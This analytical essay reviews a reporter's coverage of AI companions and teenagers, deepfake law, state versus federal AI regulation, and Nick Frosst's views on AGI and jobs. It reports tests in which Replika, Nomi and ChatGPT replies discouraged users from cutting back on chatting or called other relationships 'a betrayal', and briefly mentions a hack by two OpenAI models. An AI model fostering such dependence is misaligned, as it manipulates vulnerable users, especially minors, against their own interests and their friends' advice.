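Avi Schiffmann, who sells an AI necklace called Friend, makes a bolder claim than OpenAI or Meta, which promise to stop teenagers from mistaking a chatbot for a friend. Duffy interviewed the 23-year-old inventor for her podcast in December 2025. In CNN's description of the episode, Schiffmann says the necklace "bottles" the best human relationships he has had. It forms "memories" of everything its wearer says. Duffy also asked about Friend's controversial advertising campaign in New York and why people should embrace a new kind of relationship with AI.

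An AI companion could plausibly help some people. Someone who has just moved to a new city, or who can't sleep at three in the morning, may have nobody to talk to, and a companion that remembers last week's conversation is probably better than no conversation at all. Duffy's reporting supports this mostly with testimony. Alex Cardinell, who runs the company behind the companion app Nomi, told her that adult users had described finding meaningful support in it, including for mental health problems. Because a company hears from satisfied users and chooses which stories to pass on, these accounts show that companions help some people, but not how many or for how long.

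Cardinell also agreed that children should not use Nomi "or any other conversational AI app". A person can therefore accept the case for companions without accepting the case for teenagers' access.

In January 2026 Duffy interviewed Julie Scelfo of Mothers Against Media Addiction about parents' concerns. CNN presented the episode as practical advice on what parents need to know about chatbots and what they can do right now to protect their children. The Schiffmann and Scelfo interviews don't directly address each other, because he was defending a new kind of relationship and she was advising parents of minors. A debate about AI companions for lonely adults would need a critic who addresses that use.

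### How much teenagers rely on chatbots

Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, found that a third of teenagers had chosen AI companions over people for serious conversations and a quarter had shared personal information with them. Nearly three-quarters had tried a companion and half used one regularly, Blair reported in the Christian Post. Common Sense Media (2026) said in May that nearly a third of American teenagers find talking with AI at least as satisfying as talking with real-life friends.

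These figures show that the habit is common, but not whether it is harmful. A teenager who takes a serious problem to a chatbot may be avoiding friends or may not have any. To tell which, researchers would have to follow teenagers over time, or compare similar teenagers with and without an AI companion. Drexel University (2026) described a study suggesting that some teenagers themselves fear their attachments to chatbots are becoming unhealthy and affecting their offline lives.

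Common Sense's product tests examine how chatbots respond to users' attachment. For the report Duffy covered in April 2025, the group tested Character.AI, Replika and Nomi with Stanford researchers. When a tester told a Replika companion that friends thought the two of them talked too much, it replied that the tester shouldn't "let what others think dictate how much we talk". A Nomi bot called being with someone else "a betrayal".

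In 2026, the testers ran 168 prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. These included the earlier complaint about talking too much. ChatGPT's answer was better than Replika's because it took the friends' worry seriously, but it added, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both before and after the teen mode launched. It reliably suggested a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, but rarely when the risk was attachment to ChatGPT itself. The test shows that OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence had changed the chatbot's behavior very little, though it doesn't show that any teenager became dependent.

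### Better controls or no access

Opponents of companion chatbots for minors disagree about whether better engineering could make them acceptable. A coalition that includes the children's advocacy group Fairplay calls humanlike companions dangerous by design and says minors should not use them at all, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025). In Duffy's article, Nina Vasan, who led the Stanford side of the work, gave more conditional advice, saying children should stay away "until there are stronger safeguards".

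Common Sense and OpenAI are closer in principle on ChatGPT than their public dispute suggests. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky wrote on launch day that separate experiences for minors were the right direction. Common Sense now wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until independent tests confirm that the protections work, while OpenAI wants to improve the protections with teenagers already using it. Most parents would expect a medicine or a car seat to be tested before children use it.

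Parental controls alone are a weak safeguard. Torney and Radesky argue, based on the experience of social media, that these controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The teenagers at greatest risk may also be the least likely to have a parent who links an account and reads the alerts.

A ban also has a weakness, because it depends on the same age checks. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about Character.AI's verification plans the day after the company announced its ban. A 14-year-old who passes as 19 gets the adult product under either policy, and a ban gives that child more reason to lie.

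Even so, the case for keeping minors out is much stronger for companion chatbots than for ChatGPT. A homework helper loses nothing important if it stops talking like a friend, but a safeguard that prevented attachment to a companion would remove most of what its users came for. Character.AI came close to admitting this when it offered stories and videos in place of open-ended chat.

### Chats as evidence in court

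Even when a chatbot behaves well, users face a separate risk that their conversations could become evidence in court. Duffy devoted her June 9, 2026 episode to this risk. People tend to confide in a companion as they would in a friend or therapist, but doing so leaves a written record. OpenAI's defense in the Raine case draws on what the boy told ChatGPT about his past. A necklace that forms memories of whatever its wearer says could create a far longer record than typed chats.

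## Deepfakes, AI laws and executives' forecasts

Most victims in Duffy's deepfake stories never used the AI product that harmed them. Someone else used it to turn an ordinary photo of them into a sexual image. A teen mode or parental alert on the victim's own account can't prevent that, so the practical questions are how to get the image removed and who is held responsible.

Early in 2024 Duffy wrote about tools that can make deepfakes. Style Magazine's list of her stories includes one on Microsoft software that animates a face from a still image and an audio clip, and another on an OpenAI system that mimics voices. That November she wrote about victims of deepfakes.

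### What victims of explicit deepfakes can do

For *AI means anyone can be a victim of deepfake porn* (CNN, 2024), published the day the podcast launched, Duffy interviewed Carrie Goldberg, a New York lawyer who represents victims of sex crimes and online harassment. Goldberg first advises victims to take a screenshot. Most people want the image gone immediately, but anyone who may go to the police will need evidence.

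The next step is to ask for removal. Google, Meta and Snapchat have forms for reporting explicit images, and two nonprofit services, StopNCII.org and Take It Down, can help get an image removed from several platforms at once. Some sites don't cooperate with them. In August 2024, a bipartisan group of senators urged nearly a dozen companies, including X and Discord, to join.

All of this happens after someone has shared the image. Goldberg said "there's not much that victims can do" about prevention, and directed her advice at would-be offenders instead. Child sexual abuse laws typically covered faked images of minors, but some places had no criminal law against making or sharing explicit deepfakes of adults.

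### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. As Duffy reported, the law makes it a federal crime to share nonconsensual explicit images, whether real or computer-generated. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Fortune (2025) adds that platforms must take steps to delete duplicates.

The criminal provisions applied immediately, while platforms had a year to build a reporting system, according to Biometric Update. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal rule. It sent reminders to more than a dozen companies shortly before the May 2026 deadline, Colman writes in *The Take It Down Act is Only the Beginning*. Colman runs Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection.

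The case behind the law involved Elliston Berry, a Texas student. When she was 14, a classmate took a photo from her Instagram account, used AI to make her look nude and shared the image on Snapchat. Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said Snapchat refused for nearly a year to take it down.

Everyone Duffy quotes in her story supports the law. Ilana Beller of the advocacy group Public Citizen called intimate deepfakes "such a clear harm with no benefit", and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate said the law would finally make social media companies do their jobs. Duffy comes close to endorsing it too, writing that offenders' habit of moving to lax platforms shows the need for this kind of accountability. She mentions that two House members voted no but doesn't give their reasons. This omission matters because the law has serious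 critics who have no sympathy for the people making these images.

One of them, Greeno (2025), calls the Act a monumental step in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?* but finds its language ambiguous and its exceptions too narrow. Companies have 48 hours to decide, and many will probably remove first, because leaving up an illegal image risks trouble with the FTC while removing a lawful one mostly risks annoying a user. Someone who wants a news photo or a piece of art taken down could exploit that.

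The Act is also too narrow in some ways. It covers "non-consensual intimate visual depictions" (quoted in Lu's *How the Take It Down Act tackles nonconsensual deepfake porn*), which leaves out cloned voices and probably much of what worries teenagers. Lincoln, a high-school sophomore in Georgia, told Duffy that people can use AI to create a picture of two classmates kissing, a use she said she hadn't heard of, according to GoTranscript's *Teens weigh AI's promise against deepfake fears*. Such a picture could make a student miserable for months without being explicit enough for the law to apply.

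Victims may also want compensation, which a takedown doesn't provide. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill described in Tech.co's *Anti-Deepfake Law Passes US Senate Unanimously*, would let them sue the person responsible. Rosen (2025) argues in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence* that survivors of abusive relationships are especially vulnerable to sexual deepfakes and that state protection varies widely.

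The largest gap concerns the software that makes the images. Goldberg later sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of Ashley St. Clair over deepfakes from its chatbot Grok. According to a summary of On with Kara Swisher's *Deepfake abuse panel, featuring Laurie Segall*, Grok produced 1.8 million deepfake images in nine days. At that rate, it would produce about 400,000 more in the 48 hours a platform is allowed for removing one. A removal rule that depends on each victim finding and reporting each image can't keep up with that, so it makes sense for Goldberg to sue the company that makes the tool.

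### Spotting AI-generated video

In November 2025 Duffy interviewed Henry Ajder, who studies deepfakes and helped start a program on AI for business at Cambridge. OpenAI had recently launched its video app Sora 2, and social media feeds were filling with "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated clips. According to CNN, the two discussed how much of the boom was due to novelty, and Ajder gave advice on telling real videos from fake ones.

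Such advice may not stay useful for long. Jeremy Carrasco, who teaches people to recognize AI video, offered two clues in Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). An account's videos are probably real if it was posting similar ones before 2024. A clip that runs past ten seconds without a cut is also probably real, because most video models couldn't make one that long. Carrasco thought these techniques could soon fail and said you wouldn't be able to "spot your way out of it".

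Carrasco was probably right. The ten-second clue depends on a technical limit that companies are working to remove, and the account clue doesn't work for anyone who started posting recently. Lincoln told Duffy that he had always been able to tell AI videos apart "really, really well" until a couple of clips that week left him unsure. AARP's *AI Slop Is Dangerous. Here's How to Detect It* reported that fakes were still getting harder to recognize even as OpenAI was discontinuing Sora. Checking who posted a video and whether a reliable outlet has confirmed it should stay useful longer than looking for odd hands or lighting.

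In April 2026 Duffy spoke to Mercedes Kilmer, whose late father, the actor Val Kilmer, is to appear as an AI replica in the film *As Deep as the Grave*. CNN says Mercedes Kilmer explained why the family agreed to the replica.

### State AI laws or one national rule

Little of Duffy's confirmed work covers AI legislation beyond deepfakes. The exceptions include a story on a Republican proposal to make app stores verify users' ages, which followed a similar law in Utah, and her January 2026 episode with Julie Scelfo, which CNN introduced by mentioning new chatbot legislation. Coverage of the larger dispute over whether states should regulate AI at all has to come mainly from other reporters.

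In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's tax bill that would have stopped states and localities from regulating AI for a decade (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*). This was an extreme form of federal pre-emption, the use of national law to block or override state laws on the same subject. The clause would have blocked existing laws as well as new ones, and it defined AI broadly enough to include facial recognition and hiring software, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

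Supporters of the clause wanted to spare companies from conflicting rules. Ohio Senator Bernie Moreno said "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states", according to an Associated Press report carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee behind the clause, argued that state laws could endanger America's technological lead and a $500 million federal investment in AI systems, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Technology companies were asking Congress for one law that would override dozens of state laws.

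Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester answered that states have "always been a laboratory for democracy" and were acting where Washington had not. In a letter reported by The Sun Malaysia, state officials objected that the bill contained no national rules to replace the state laws it would block, including laws against AI-generated pornography and deepfakes meant to mislead voters. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told PolitiFact that ten years, the length of the proposed ban, is a long time in a child's life.

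The officials' objection is decisive. Moreno's complaint about a patchwork is reasonable, since a chatbot maker might face different age limits and warnings in every state, but it supports a national standard. The House clause would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without setting one. The Take It Down Act better shows what a national rule can do, though Congress passed it only after many states had banned explicit deepfakes.

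Senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed it. Cruz, who co-wrote the Take It Down Act, had led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* noted that supporters were soon regrouping. By November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding pre-emption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill.

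States kept legislating anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Illinois lawmakers had almost unanimously approved a bill requiring AI developers to hire an independent auditor. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed a threat from Trump, saying "we're pretty independent". The auditor would check only whether a developer follows its own policies, so a company with weak policies could pass easily. In Virginia, legislators introduced two chatbot bills. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) by JCOTS, a state technology commission, reviews both bills and the emotional risks of AI companions.

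The federal debate has since moved toward the most powerful AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026), Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut argued in September 2026 that the industry can't protect Americans and called for binding rules. His call came days after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk backed a slowdown in AI development. Trump preferred a voluntary safety accord, which the comedian Jon Stewart ridiculed in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

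In early December, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a federal regulator and none would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed one, companies would get a national minimum standard but would still face the patchwork of state laws Moreno complained about.

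### Nick Frosst's case against AGI

Many AI executives say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental tasks. Nick Frosst thinks they should aim for something else. He co-founded Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, after working under the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at Google. Duffy interviewed him before a live audience in New York in January 2026 and released the interview the next month.

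BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous* reported that Frosst had already attacked Altman on another podcast for promoting AI's power while warning that it might threaten humanity. In Terms of Service's *Could AI become smarter than humans?*, Frosst tells Duffy that AGI is a poorly defined marketing term that helps companies raise money. Cohere's slogan is "ROI, not AGI", where ROI means return on investment. Frosst's skepticism and Altman's optimism suit their respective businesses about equally well.

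Frosst's technical argument is that language models are necessary for humanlike intelligence but not enough by themselves, and that reaching it would take several new inventions unrelated to the transformer, the design behind today's models. When Duffy took this to mean that AGI was more than a decade away, he corrected her, saying that nobody can predict when the inventions will arrive because nobody knows what they are. That undercuts confident forecasts of AGI by 2029 as much as confident claims that it is far off.

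Frosst also defines AGI unusually, as "a computer that you treat as a person". Character.AI's chatbots arguably already met that definition for the teenagers who confided in them. When Duffy raised the deep relationships people form with chatbots, Frosst replied that people bonded with inanimate things long before language models. He thought the remedies were better mental health care and less loneliness. He admitted that the problem matters less to Cohere, which doesn't sell chatbots for personal use.

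The definition also makes his forecast hard to test, because a model could outperform most professionals at their work without anyone treating it as a person. The executives have been closer to right in 2026 on the narrower question of how fast AI improves. In October, in *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. AI experts had been too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Nobody at Duffy's event raised a hand when Frosst asked who expected AGI within three years, but the views of a room of podcast listeners are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

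### Existential risk

Frosst told Duffy that AI does not pose an existential risk. He worries about misinformation and especially economic inequality, and thinks talk of future catastrophe distracts from existing harms. He called an open letter urging a pause in AI development "pretty silly" in retrospect and said people weren't having that discussion much anymore.

The debate resumed within eight months, when Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slowdown. Frosst was wrong about where it was going, although the three executives' support doesn't prove that the danger is real.

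A deeper weakness in Frosst's argument is that it ties catastrophe to AGI. An AI system that was good enough at something like hacking could do enormous damage without resembling a person. The hack by two OpenAI models that Duffy discussed with Steven Adler fell far short of threatening humanity, but it involved the kind of language model Frosst considers merely useful.

### Teenagers and entry-level jobs

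Frosst doesn't expect a "job apocalypse" either. He pointed out that more than 90% of people farmed before the Industrial Revolution and about 2% do now, and that hardly anyone wants to go back. He expects AI's effect on work to be slower than people think and good in the long run, if governments, unions and employers prepare for it. Duffy pressed him on who should act, since she often hears the industry say only that someone should.

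Three weeks before releasing the Frosst interview, Duffy put out an episode with three high-school students about Silicon Valley leaders' warnings that entry-level jobs are the most exposed to AI. One of the students, Lincoln, hopes to go into politics and hadn't changed his plans, but he had friends who had revised their college plans because of AI. He already used ChatGPT to edit mock bills for a youth assembly and expected to need AI skills to compete.

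He advised other students to learn how AI works in the field they love. That is sensible for one student, but the skill stops being an advantage if every applicant learns the same tools, and it can't bring back a junior position that a company has decided not to fill.

The economic evidence from 2026 fits Frosst's view of the pace better than talk of an apocalypse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour at US businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its recent range. If companies were replacing office workers with AI on a huge scale, productivity should be rising quickly.

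Frosst's worry about inequality also has some support. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income that quarter, and 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in December. AI may not be the main cause, and neither figure isolates young workers. Hiring of new graduates would be a much better test for the students in Duffy's episode.
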